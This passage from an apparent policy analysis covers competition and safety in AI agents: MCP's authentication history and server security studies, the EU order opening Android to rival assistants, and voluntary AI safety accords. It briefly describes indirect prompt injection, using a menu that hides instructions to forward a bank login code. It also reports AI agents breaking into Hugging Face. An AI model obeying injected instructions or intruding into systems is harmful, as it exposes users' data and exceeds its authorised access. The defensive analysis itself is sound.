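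But a shared foundation has not ended the contest to set standards. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several other agent protocols, including projects from IBM and Cisco. Agentic Resource Discovery, a newer protocol with authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, helps agents find services. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which ones they find. Companies that can no longer gain much from a private method of calling tools may still gain from deciding which tools come up first.

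### Why a developer gives away a standard

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that the company released MCP because even the best models were cut off from the data they needed, and the protocol would help them give better answers. Smaller developers have the most to gain from the protocol.

Suppose a connector costs a tool's maker $20,000 and earns $1,000 for each percentage point of the market it reaches. The table uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of companies' spending in 2023:

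| What the connector works with | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models only | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Anthropic's models only | $12,000 | −$8,000 |
| Both | $62,000 | $42,000 |

Without a common standard, the tool's maker builds only for OpenAI. A standard makes the tool available to Anthropic's customers too, so Anthropic gains more from it than OpenAI does. This fits Katz and Shapiro's conclusion that firms with small networks tend to favor compatibility.

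Anthropic has gained many tools since then, and its directory for Claude listed more than 950 MCP servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Anthropic's share of companies' spending has also grown, but better models could explain much of that increase.

Anthropic may also have wanted to prevent a rival from setting a closed standard. If most tool makers had built for a format that only OpenAI's products could use, Anthropic's customers would have had fewer tools. An early, free standard gave tool makers less reason to commit to a closed one. The evidence for this motive is indirect, since Anthropic would have released the same protocol if it had only wanted more tools.

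Rivals had already adopted MCP when Anthropic donated it to the foundation, but they still had reason to worry that Anthropic would later restrict it. Regibeau and Rockett's model shows why a promise of future compatibility may not be credible. Giving the protocol to a separate organization made Anthropic's promise easier to believe, which gave rivals less reason to develop a replacement.

A developer can also keep influence over a standard it gives away. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's inventors, remains a release manager, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 says that core maintainers choose the priorities, and that proposals that fit them get faster review and have the best chance of acceptance. An AI developer with people among the core maintainers can push for features its products need and prepare for them early.

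That influence has limits. Amazon contributed Tasks, an extension for long-running work, so Anthropic is not the only company shaping the protocol. In 2026 the maintainers also adopted a rule requiring at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. This makes it harder to use sudden changes against competitors, a tactic that Farrell and Klemperer describe. Anthropic's continuing role is well documented, but there is no comparable evidence that it gave MCP away to get that role or has used the role to hurt rivals.

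The best-supported explanation is that Anthropic wanted more useful models. It is also the most encouraging for competition, because Anthropic can gain from a larger supply of tools even when its rivals use them too.

### What still ties customers to a developer

A customer that changes models can keep its MCP servers but still find the move difficult. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, argue that MCP lowers switching costs, but that each host still partly controls model selection, authentication and the user's experience. A developer can therefore support the standard and use the features around it to keep customers, which they call a "standard-as-moat" dynamic.

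An agent's memory may become the strongest reason for a company to stay with the agent's developer. After a year of work, an agent may have stored the company's preferences, past decisions and unfinished tasks in the developer's system. Suppose that before MCP, switching developers would have cost the company $200,000 to rebuild its tool connections and $100,000 to recreate this memory. If MCP removes 90 percent of the first cost, the total falls from $300,000 to $120,000. Most of that is the cost of recreating the memory, which could keep growing as the agent works. If it reached $280,000, switching would cost as much as it did before MCP.

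Authentication need not tie a company so strongly to one AI developer. An MCP extension lets a company's administrator approve a connection once through the company's own identity system, and employees then get access when they sign in. The company can keep that system with any other AI developer that supports the extension. Other features are harder to move. Anthropic's tunnels to servers on private networks and its performance dashboards for connectors in its directory are specific to Claude.

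MCP therefore reduces the reward for being the first developer to collect a large set of tools, but does much less to reduce the reward for being the first to store a customer's memory. Like a shared request format, it also makes customers quicker to leave a developer that falls behind and quicker to return, provided their memory can move too.

### Authentication came after adoption

The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to check who was calling them. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link this to MCP's origins as a way to connect programs on one computer. The designers of SS7 had similarly expected only trusted companies to use their network.

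The first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification included principles for protecting users, which required hosts to obtain explicit consent before exposing a user's data or using a tool. But the protocol could not enforce this, because a tool call does not show the server whether the host obtained consent.

Later versions added a standard way to control access through OAuth. OAuth lets a person sign in to a service, such as a file store, and give an application a token that grants limited access, without sharing their password with the application.

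| Version of MCP | Main change to authentication |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirement for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth becomes the standard framework for remote connections |
| June 2025 | Servers must check that a token was meant for them |
| November 2025 | A new preferred method for applications to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Stricter checks on which login service issued an approval, and no reuse of an application's credentials with another service |

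Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the latest changes may look modest individually, because most apply practices that other software already used. They matter more in MCP, where one application may connect to many servers that trust different login services. The July version also prohibits a server from sending the user a question unless it is handling a request from that user's client, a restriction that earlier versions only recommended.

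Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization "OPTIONAL", so a remote server can admit anyone and still comply. This makes sense for a server that provides public weather reports, but the exemption also covers one that holds private customer records.

A narrower rule could require authentication for any tool that changes data or returns private information. Servers can already label tools as read-only or destructive, which might help a host decide when to ask for approval. However, the official Model Context Protocol specification bars hosts from trusting these labels unless they trust the server, because a server can label a destructive tool as read-only.

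### How many servers are insecure

Zhou and colleagues searched the public internet for MCP servers and confirmed 7,973. Of these, 40.55 percent required no authentication, 29 percent used a fixed key or token, and 30.45 percent used OAuth. In a random sample of the servers without authentication, most appeared to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, exposed more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names and addresses.

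OAuth did not guarantee good security either. The researchers tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. This sample probably makes the protocol look worse than it is, because they could not test 316 servers with strict company access controls.

Padilla (2026) reports in *Exposed by Design* that 91.8 percent of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth. This figure includes servers that may have used a fixed key. The equivalent figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70 percent, but the two studies found their servers in different ways, so the difference doesn't mean that security had worsened.

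Padilla found that 41.6 percent of the servers confirmed in one search had disappeared about three days later, and takes this as a sign that programmers launch servers without a security review. It could also mean that many were short-lived experiments, which would make the high rates of missing authentication less alarming. Both studies cover publicly reachable servers, so they provide little information about servers inside company networks. Neither can show whether the July 2026 version improved security, because their data come from before programmers had time to adopt it.

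These failures are weak evidence of racing between AI labs, because many of the servers come from outside programmers who probably wanted to get something working with little effort. But labs benefit from having more tools, so they have a reason to keep the requirements for new servers light. MCP's maintainers added OAuth to the standard within about four months, far faster than telephone companies fixed SS7, but the maintainers cannot make every server's owner use OAuth.

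### Identity, logs and incident records

MCP's authorization method assumes that a person approves access in a web browser. This works poorly when an agent acts while its user is asleep, or when it gives part of a job to another agent. Suppose a company's AI travel agent asks a second agent to book a hotel for up to $300. The hotel's server needs to verify which company the second agent works for, who authorized the booking and how much the agent may spend. An ordinary API key shows only that the caller has the key.

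Agent identity is one of the five priorities in the MCP roadmap. The maintainers want servers to recognize agents through existing identity standards, and agents to be able to pass on only part of their authority. This work is unfinished. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is also working with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers on gaps in the protocol's security, including identity and access (CoSAI, 2026).

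The US standards agency, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It asked for information on agent security by March 9 and for comments on a paper about agent identity and authorization by April 2. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST's guidance would not be binding, but its frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers require from suppliers, so developers that want those customers would have a commercial reason to comply. By October 2026, NIST had also joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate member.

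Common records would help people find out what an agent did. The July 2026 version of MCP, previewed in Model Context Protocol (2026), includes shared names for tracing data. A company can use them to follow one request from the host through the client and server to any other system the server uses. In the hotel example, an investigator could find out whether the first agent gave the wrong spending limit or the second agent ignored the right one. This works only if every company involved keeps its records and is willing to share them.

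Common incident records are further off, and the roadmap's five priorities do not include them. Such a record could identify the agent, its model version, the tools it used, the person who authorized the task and the harm that followed. If all companies recorded these details the same way, researchers could count how often each type of failure happened and compare models. Shared identities and tracing data would supply some of the details, but companies would also need a reason to report failures, since doing so might send customers to a rival.

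### One place for controls

A common protocol lets a company control many agents from one place. The company can put a gateway, a program that checks and forwards messages, between its agents and their tools. Li, Song and colleagues built a system at Alibaba Cloud that identifies each caller and lets it use only certain tools.

In the example with 5 models and 200 tools, suppose a company wants a person to approve every deletion of customer records. Without a common protocol or a gateway, it might have to add this rule to many of its 1,000 adapters. With a gateway, it can write the rule once, and the rule stays in place when the company changes models.

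The July 2026 version makes such gateways easier to build. Earlier versions put the tool's name only inside the message, where ordinary web gateways needed considerable extra work to read it. The new version also puts the name in a header, which these gateways can read without opening the message. Servers must reject a call if the header does not match the message.

Gateways can also remove one reason to compete by weakening safeguards. If a customer's gateway stops every unapproved deletion, an AI developer cannot win that customer by offering a model that deletes records without asking. The limit on modem power had a similar effect.

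But a gateway can check only the tool and its inputs, which may not reveal the agent's purpose. It can block a payment above $1,000 but may not detect that an ordinary-looking email is part of a fraud. Like the FCC's rules for telephone equipment, it works best against harms that people can identify at the point of connection. It also protects only the companies that install it.

### Faster use of untested agents

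MCP also removes a delay that gave people time to discover problems. Suppose a company needed 12 weeks to connect a new model to 200 tools, adding them at a steady pace. If somebody found a dangerous fault after three weeks, the model would have had access to only 50 tools. With MCP, it could have had all 200 from the first day.

Adoption has moved faster than some of the controls. Padilla cites a count of more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP servers in May 2026, 18 months after the protocol's release. Anthropic reported in July that monthly downloads had quadrupled that year, but the maintainers were still working out how a server should recognize an agent acting for a user who isn't present.

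Programmers would have connected agents to many of these systems even without MCP, but probably more slowly and with custom code that was harder to monitor. A shared protocol is therefore likely to reduce common harms, such as unauthorized purchases and deleted files, in the long run if companies use its authentication and put gateways in place. The case for it is weaker with highly capable agents that could do serious harm through tools they have permission to use. A gateway may not recognize that harm, and the protocol gives these agents access to more systems sooner.

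A company can insist on authentication and human approval before it connects a new model, but the protocol does not require either. A lab that delayed a release until its customers had these controls would put itself at a disadvantage, because those customers could connect the same tools to a rival's model in the meantime.

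## The EU order to open Android to rival AI assistants

Adopting an agent protocol is voluntary, so a company that controls an important product can keep rival agents out of it. On Android phones, Google gives its Gemini assistant abilities that it withholds from rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share these abilities, most of them by August 2027. The Commission also let Google require rivals to pass a security check before they get the most powerful abilities. That check could make safety a condition of reaching phone users, or Google could use it to delay competitors.

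### What Article 6(7) requires

The order applies the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that places duties on gatekeepers, the large platform firms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(7), which covers operating systems and virtual assistants, requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the same hardware and software features that its own services use. The gatekeeper may restrict access to protect the integrity of its system, but only through measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

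Google has had to comply with the DMA since March 2024, but Article 6(7) doesn't list the features an AI assistant needs. In January 2026 the Commission opened a "specification proceeding," a six-month procedure for spelling out how a gatekeeper must meet one of its duties. It published draft measures for comment in April and then issued the final version.

The result is legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), but the procedure cannot lead to a fine because it does not examine whether Google has broken the law. If Google ignored the order, the Commission could open a separate case, which could lead to a fine. Houthoff's *Google fined* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 for other breaches of the DMA.

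### Ordering dinner with a rival assistant

The order covers 11 Android features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups. One of its examples is an assistant that orders food from a restaurant. A user driving home, for instance, might want to order their usual meal through ChatGPT.

A driver has to be able to call up the assistant without touching the phone. Many Android phones have a low-power chip that listens for "Hey Google" even when the screen is off. Scott Morton (2026) explains in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that Google had closed this route to other developers. Google also reserved the long press on the home button, which opens a Google service and gives it access to what is on the screen. A driver who wanted ChatGPT would have had to open the app by hand.

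The assistant then needs context, because it can't work out what "the usual" is without seeing earlier orders. Android has a central index of data that apps choose to store on the phone. Only the phone's default assistant could search it, and a phone can have only one default at a time. The order opens this index to other assistants if the apps and the user agree to share the data. It also lets rivals use the phone's sensors and screen to make unprompted suggestions, such as a restaurant when the user is chatting with a friend about dinner.

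Next, the assistant has to place the order. If the delivery app offers ordering as a ready-made function, the assistant can call it, much as an agent calls a tool through MCP. Otherwise it can use screen automation, in which Android opens the delivery app in a separate virtual window and the assistant picks the dish and enters the address as a person would, while the user does something else. Google had reserved both methods for its own services, so ChatGPT could have suggested a meal but not ordered it this way.

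Finally, the assistant needs resources to keep working in the background after the screen goes dark. It may also use a small AI model that runs on the phone, which responds faster than a distant server and works without an internet connection. Other apps could already call some of Google's on-device models, but the order guarantees them the same performance that Google's services get. Rivals can also install their own models on the same terms.

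| Group | Feature | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake words | No |
| Context | Central access to apps' data stored on the phone | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware suggestions | Yes |
| Context | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Ready-made functions in other apps | Yes |
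| Actions | Screen automation | Yes |
| Actions | Changing phone settings | Yes |
| Resources | Use of the phone's built-in AI models | No |
| Resources | Installing other AI models | No |
| Resources | Running in the background | No |

Google must provide all this free of charge on every manufacturer's Android phones. Rivals' access must work as well as Google's own, without extra settings screens. An assistant does not have to be the phone's default to get this access. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must receive it at the same time as Gemini.

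The deadline is the release of Android 18 or August 1, 2027, whichever comes first. Google has until the release of Android 19, or August 1, 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Until then, someone who uses Claude for work and ChatGPT for errands may be able to activate only one of them by voice.

### Certification for the most powerful features

An ordinary Android app runs in a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' data. An assistant that can read and act across apps could do far more damage if an attacker took control of it. One method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the assistant will read. For example, a restaurant's online menu might contain invisible instructions to open the user's messages and forward a bank's login code. Unlike a sandboxed chatbot, an assistant with screen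 automation might be able to reach those messages.

The Commission therefore lets Google limit five features to assistants that meet certain standards of privacy, security and integrity. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, describes several criteria:

- The assistant must reason well enough to interpret what a user wants and act on it independently.
- It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks," meaning dangers specific to AI agents.
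- Its developer must keep up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for checking how well the assistant resists attacks.

Google writes the detailed terms, which must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, and it cannot add commercial conditions. The requirement for advanced reasoning is odd as a safety rule, since it might exclude a simple assistant that is safer because it does less.

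A developer can apply for certification from Google or from an independent authority. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves these authorities, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals.

| Date | What must happen |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | Google publishes draft terms for comment |
| May 1, 2027 | Google publishes final terms and starts accepting applications |
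| Within four weeks of each application | The applicant gets a decision |
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for most features |
| August 1, 2028 | Deadline for several assistants to listen for wake words at once |

A developer that applies on the first day should have an answer by May 29, about nine weeks before the features are due. If the answer is no, there is time for two more four-week assessments, but only if the developer can fix the problem almost immediately.

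Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant, but only if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause severe and immediate harm to users. Some power of this kind is necessary because an attack that spreads through an assistant could affect many phones before an outside body reviewed the case. But Wolters Kluwer objects that the decision does not specify how strong the evidence must be, and that Google's automated tools for disabling apps have blocked harmless ones in the past.

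### How the rules changed after April

The final decision gives Google more time and more control than the draft did.

| | April 2026 draft | July 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | January 1, 2027 for most features | August 1, 2027 |
| Access to the most powerful features | General eligibility rules | Google may require certification for five features |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all reports as they fall due | Public version of the final report on each feature, and of others if the Commission asks |
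| Wake words | Google must create or open an API | Google must provide the ability, by whatever method |

The change in the last row affects how compliance can be checked. When a rule requires a documented API, outside developers can call the API and see whether it works as described. A rule about results leaves the design to Google, which is close to what Farrell and Klemperer recommend for industries where technology is changing. But the Commission then has to test whether a rival's assistant works as well as Gemini, and with fewer public reports it will get less help from outsiders.

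The Android order contrasts more sharply with the Commission's March 2025 decision on Apple, which specified how Apple must open features of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, to other companies' connected devices. According to Wolters Kluwer, that decision held that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper." It treated integrity as narrower than security and privacy, and noted that legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as reasons to limit access. It also ruled out arguments based on trust, because outsiders can't verify whether a gatekeeper trusts someone for good reasons. Yet several of the Android criteria are in effect tests of whether a developer is trustworthy.

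Wolters Kluwer offers two explanations. The Commission may believe that Google can screen its rivals without causing them much difficulty, or it may consider AI agents riskier than the devices in the Apple case. The analysis finds the second more likely. A headset with a design flaw usually behaves the same way each time, whereas an assistant's behavior can change with every web page it reads, so there is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. That case supports checking assistants, but it does not show that Google should do the checking.

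### Google's objections and the Commission's reply

Google responded on the day of the decision with Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, a short statement arguing that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers vet them. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, gave a more detailed version in August. They run security and privacy for Android, and they make four main complaints about the final measures:

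- Any app can ask for live data from the microphone, camera and screen without certification.
- Users must have a way to bypass certification and give an uncertified app powers such as screen automation.
- Outside authorities can certify assistants without oversight by Google or phone makers.
- Standards for securing AI agents barely exist. The European standards body ETSI published basic security requirements for AI in December 2025, but they do not deal with the particular risks of agents.

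The Commission says the order contains "robust safeguards." Users choose which assistants to install and what each may access, and EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity continue to apply. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*).

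Google's complaint about live data has some merit. Access to a microphone or the screen can reveal as much as the stored data for which the Commission does allow certification. The Commission requires the same user consent as for Google's services, but consent does little to stop a scammer who talks someone through the settings. Kleidermacher and Liderman also quote a security specialist, Ashwini Rao, who warns of "consent fatigue." A user who is asked for permission at each of ten steps in a dinner order soon learns to tap yes without reading.

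The bypass is harder to judge because it weakens protection for the people who most need it but also limits Google's power over competitors. If Google wrongly refused to certify an assistant, users could still give that assistant access.

If Wolters Kluwer has read the decision correctly, Google would approve the certifiers and could revoke certificates, so the complaint about outside certifiers looks overstated. But Google wants the final say on each assistant.

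Kleidermacher and Liderman also cite figures on fraud, including an estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year. These figures show that scams are common, but they don't show that opening Android would increase them. A scammer could also try to hijack Gemini, which already has deep access to Android. Twelve outside security specialists signed the post. Several of them work for testing and certification companies, which know the subject well but could gain business from stricter certification.

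Apple (2026) raised similar objections to the draft, warning of accidental recording by voice-activated assistants, risks from sharing apps' data, and conflicts with EU cybersecurity law. Apple has a stake in the outcome because Article 6(7) applies to iPhones too. *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) treats the two companies' security arguments as a lobbying strategy. The arguments can be part of a lobbying strategy and still be partly right, as AT&T's warnings about rival telephone equipment were.

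Google and its critics disagree mainly about who should judge an assistant's safety. Wolters Kluwer argues that phrases such as "adequately hardened" give the Commission nothing to measure, so Google will in practice decide whether its competitors qualify. *The DMA Compliance Trap*, published by the think tank EPICENTER in April 2026, proposes a solution. Every assistant would get ordinary app-level access, but deep access would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Criteria set under a general law would give Google less room to favor itself. However, if Google is right that standards for agents are still immature, the certificate would not yet test for the dangers that matter most here.

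### Whether the order is needed

Scott Morton, an economist writing for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues for intervention by comparing AI assistants with search engines. Google paid Apple about 36 percent of the revenue from searches on Apple devices to be their default search engine, and required Android phone makers to install Google Search. A US court found in 2024 that such agreements had illegally maintained a monopoly. The agreements deprived rivals of the searches they needed to improve their products. Scott Morton argues that Google could do the same in AI by keeping Android's best features for Gemini, which would learn from users its rivals could not reach. The authorities spent more than a decade trying to curb Google's conduct in search, with little success, so she thinks it is better to act before one company dominates the market.

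Most people carry one phone, which gives its maker a strong position, but they can use several assistants on it, and the evidence on switching suggests that many do. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity together already have tens of millions of daily users on Android. Scott Morton acknowledges that AI services may face even more competition today than search did when Google made its first exclusive deals, so the danger she describes is a prediction. It becomes more plausible as people use assistants less for answers and more for tasks such as ordering dinner, where a sandboxed app is at a serious disadvantage.

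She also expects the order to attract AI investment to Europe, because a new company would know it could reach Android users on equal terms. Daring Fireball's *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026) predicts nearly the opposite. In the outcome it considers most likely, Google builds all the required features and no major assistant uses them, since they would exist only on Android and only in the EU. The DMA had earlier led Apple to let other companies' browser engines run on iPhones in the EU, and no company had released one. Supporting an assistant on Android is probably less work than building a browser engine for one region, and assistants have more to gain, so this precedent is weak evidence at best.

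Google could also withdraw Gemini's deep access in the EU instead of sharing it, although Daring Fireball doubts that the order allows this. New features may reach the EU late because Google must offer them to rivals at the same time. Apple has already kept its new AI version of Siri off iPhones in the EU and blames the DMA for the delay.

The order covers only Android. Apple's new Siri will use Google's Gemini models under a deal announced in January 2026. Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate this deal separately, because it could help Google on iPhones just as the Commission tries to weaken Google's advantage on Android.

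### Court cases over Android and WhatsApp

On September 28, 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert listed the case, T-639/26, as pending in early December. Google argues that the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

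Google is also challenging a separate order to share search data with competitors. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) shows that Google's warning of "irreversible harm" to users' privacy was about the search order, not the Android order. *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026) reports that Google asked the court to suspend the search order while the case continues. A challenge in the EU courts does not automatically suspend a decision, so Google still has to publish its draft certification terms by February 1 unless the court intervenes.

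A dispute over WhatsApp shows what happens without a rule like Article 6(7). In October 2025 its owner, Meta, changed WhatsApp's business terms to ban general-purpose chatbots from January 15, 2026, while keeping its own Meta AI in the app. Article 6(7) does not cover messaging apps, so regulators turned to ordinary competition law. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy, and the Commission opened an investigation. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it intended to order temporary access for rivals. In March Meta said it would readmit them in Europe for 12 months, for a fee, while the investigation continued.

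The regulators could act on WhatsApp within months because Meta only had to restore access that rivals used to have, while Google has to build much of what the Commission ordered. But Article 6(7) requires Google to provide access for free, whereas Meta could respond to the WhatsApp investigation by charging a price that rivals might not be able to afford.

### What the order may do to racing

Google does not yet have to provide any of the 11 features, so the effects on racing are a matter of inference.

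In the telephone and payment cases, firms could win lasting customers by moving first, and compatibility reduced that reward. Google's advantage on Android, by contrast, comes mainly from owning the operating system. Releasing a better model sooner would not have let OpenAI put its assistant on the home button. Opening Android therefore does more to remove Google's protection from rivals than to reduce the reward for moving first, and it may give those rivals a new reason to hurry.

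Suppose Gemini has 10 million users on phones and a rival releases a better model, which Google takes three months to match. While Android is closed, only 3 percent of those users move to the rival, because its assistant can't carry out tasks in other apps. Once Android is open, 15 percent move. If they all return when Gemini catches up, the rival gains 0.9 million user-months in the closed market and 4.5 million in the open one. Opening Android therefore multiplies by five what the rival gains on phones from being ahead and what Google loses from being late.

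Other parts of the order have the opposite effect. Google must offer new functions to rivals at the same time as to Gemini, so it gains less by rushing out a phone feature. Access to data stored on the phone also makes it easier for users to change assistants. A new assistant could find last month's dinner orders in the delivery app, if the app shares them. It still wouldn't have what the old assistant remembered about the user, which stays with that assistant's developer. The order should therefore weaken the incentive to lock in phone users early but increase the pressure to have the best model at any given time.

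The order probably adds few competitors to the race for the most capable models. The companies best placed to use it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, already develop their own models. Smaller European firms could build assistants on other companies' models, which would increase competition for phone users but not the number of frontier labs. European phone users are only one source of income for these labs, so the order would probably speed up or slow down their model development only slightly.

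Certification could relieve some of the pressure. As under Part 68, a developer would gain little by skipping safety work to launch sooner, because its assistant could not get screen automation until it resisted prompt injection. But AT&T's own equipment also had to meet the Part 68 limits, while the European Commission describes the Android conditions as limits on third parties. If Gemini does not have to pass the same tests, Google can release an update while its competitors wait for approval.

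How much that matters depends partly on whether a developer must reapply after putting a new model into a certified assistant. If so, each upgrade could be delayed by up to four weeks. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured on OpenRouter, where switching is unusually easy, a typical frontier model loses about a fifth of its share of spending in that time. If developers don't have to reapply, a certificate could cover a model that nobody has tested. A compromise would be to allow small updates immediately, require a new assessment for a new model, and apply the same rule to Gemini.

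The bypass makes certification less important for both purposes. If many users turn it on, uncertified assistants can reach them, so Google will find it harder to delay rivals and developers will have less reason to meet the standard. If few users turn it on, developers will still need certification to reach most people, and it will matter a great deal whether Google grants it fairly.

Even a strict and fair program would address only some of the harms that racing might cause. The criteria concern how an assistant behaves on a phone, so a lab could meet all of them while cutting back on safety research for its next system.

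## Common safety standards for AI developers

Google's certification rules will cover how an assistant behaves on a phone, but other safety standards apply to the developer and its most capable models. Unlike a shared interface, which leaves each developer to decide how much safety work to do, a safety standard sets a minimum for everyone. This makes a careful developer less vulnerable to competition from rivals that would otherwise do less safety work.

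If one lab tests each new model for six weeks and its rival does not test at all, the careful lab launches six weeks later every time. A common standard that requires both to test for six weeks removes this disadvantage, but only if it covers every serious competitor and somebody notices when a company breaks it.

### Firms that would comply and firms that would cheat

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made an early version of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. Companies usually make products safe because they fear losing customers, being sued or breaking regulations. Askell and colleagues thought all three pressures were weaker in AI, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. If companies would prefer to take fewer risks but fear falling behind, they have a collective action problem, and cooperation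 could leave them all better off.

Whether a common standard alone solves the problem depends on what a firm gains by breaking it. The table shows one firm's profit in two situations. In the first, customers would notice if only that firm skipped safety work, and some would leave. In the second, they would not notice.

| The firm's choice | Profit if its rival does the safety work | Profit if its rival skips it |
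|---|---|---|
| Do the safety work | $50 million | $10 million |
| Skip it, when customers would notice | $40 million | $30 million |
| Skip it, when customers would not notice | $60 million | $30 million |

When customers would notice, the firm wants to do whatever its rival does. It earns more by complying if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to comply. A standard can then work without penalties, because the firm mainly needs good evidence that its rival will comply, such as a published audit.

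When customers would not notice, the firm earns more by skipping the safety work the standard requires, whether or not its rival complies. Assurance that the rival will comply doesn't help, because the firm can undercut a rival that does. Only a penalty changes the firm's choice. If the rival complies, cheating earns the firm an extra $10 million, so the fine has to exceed $40 million if inspectors catch one breach in four, or $10 million if they catch every breach.

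Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in this example:

- Trust between developers raises the probability that a firm assigns to its rival's compliance.
- A larger shared gain from cooperation raises the $50 million.
- Less exposure to a rival that cheats raises the $10 million. At $20 million, the firm whose customers would notice needs only 50 percent confidence in its rival.
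- A smaller advantage from cheating lowers the $60 million.
- A larger shared loss when everyone cheats lowers the $30 million.

It is hard to tell which situation real AI companies are in. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the call. A company that would slow down if others did has reason to support such a call publicly, but so does a company that hopes to keep going while its rivals slow down.

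Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that being first may not matter much in AI, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. In that case, companies would have less reason to neglect safety and less need for a common standard.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. (xAI is now part of SpaceX.) As Gan describes it, each company agrees to four layers of control:

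1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

The second layer addresses a problem that OpenAI may already have had. According to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the company ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its AI agents broke into the model library Hugging Face. An internal team will make little difference if managers can overrule it whenever a launch is urgent.

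The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

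These deadlines are easy to check, but meeting them shows only that a company has a team and an auditor. The minimum standards are also internal, and if each company writes its own, the most careful one can still lose time to a rival with a lower minimum. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and these meetings could eventually produce a common standard.

Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding." Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other." Policing each other would be difficult because the Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. In the example above, a firm would have little evidence about its rival and would face no fine for breaking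 the commitments.

Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favorable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) calls this approach to self-regulation "in many ways a positive step." Self-regulation can start faster than a law, and auditors may find faults that a company wants to fix anyway. The Accord also says that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

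The United States also has voluntary government reviews. *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (Ferraro, 2026) describes an order that told agencies to create a process for developers to submit their most advanced models 30 days before release. A lab that takes part could fall a month behind a lab that doesn't, unless it finishes other work during the review.

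### The EU's Code of Practice and late standards

The EU combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Its AI Act places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk." The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

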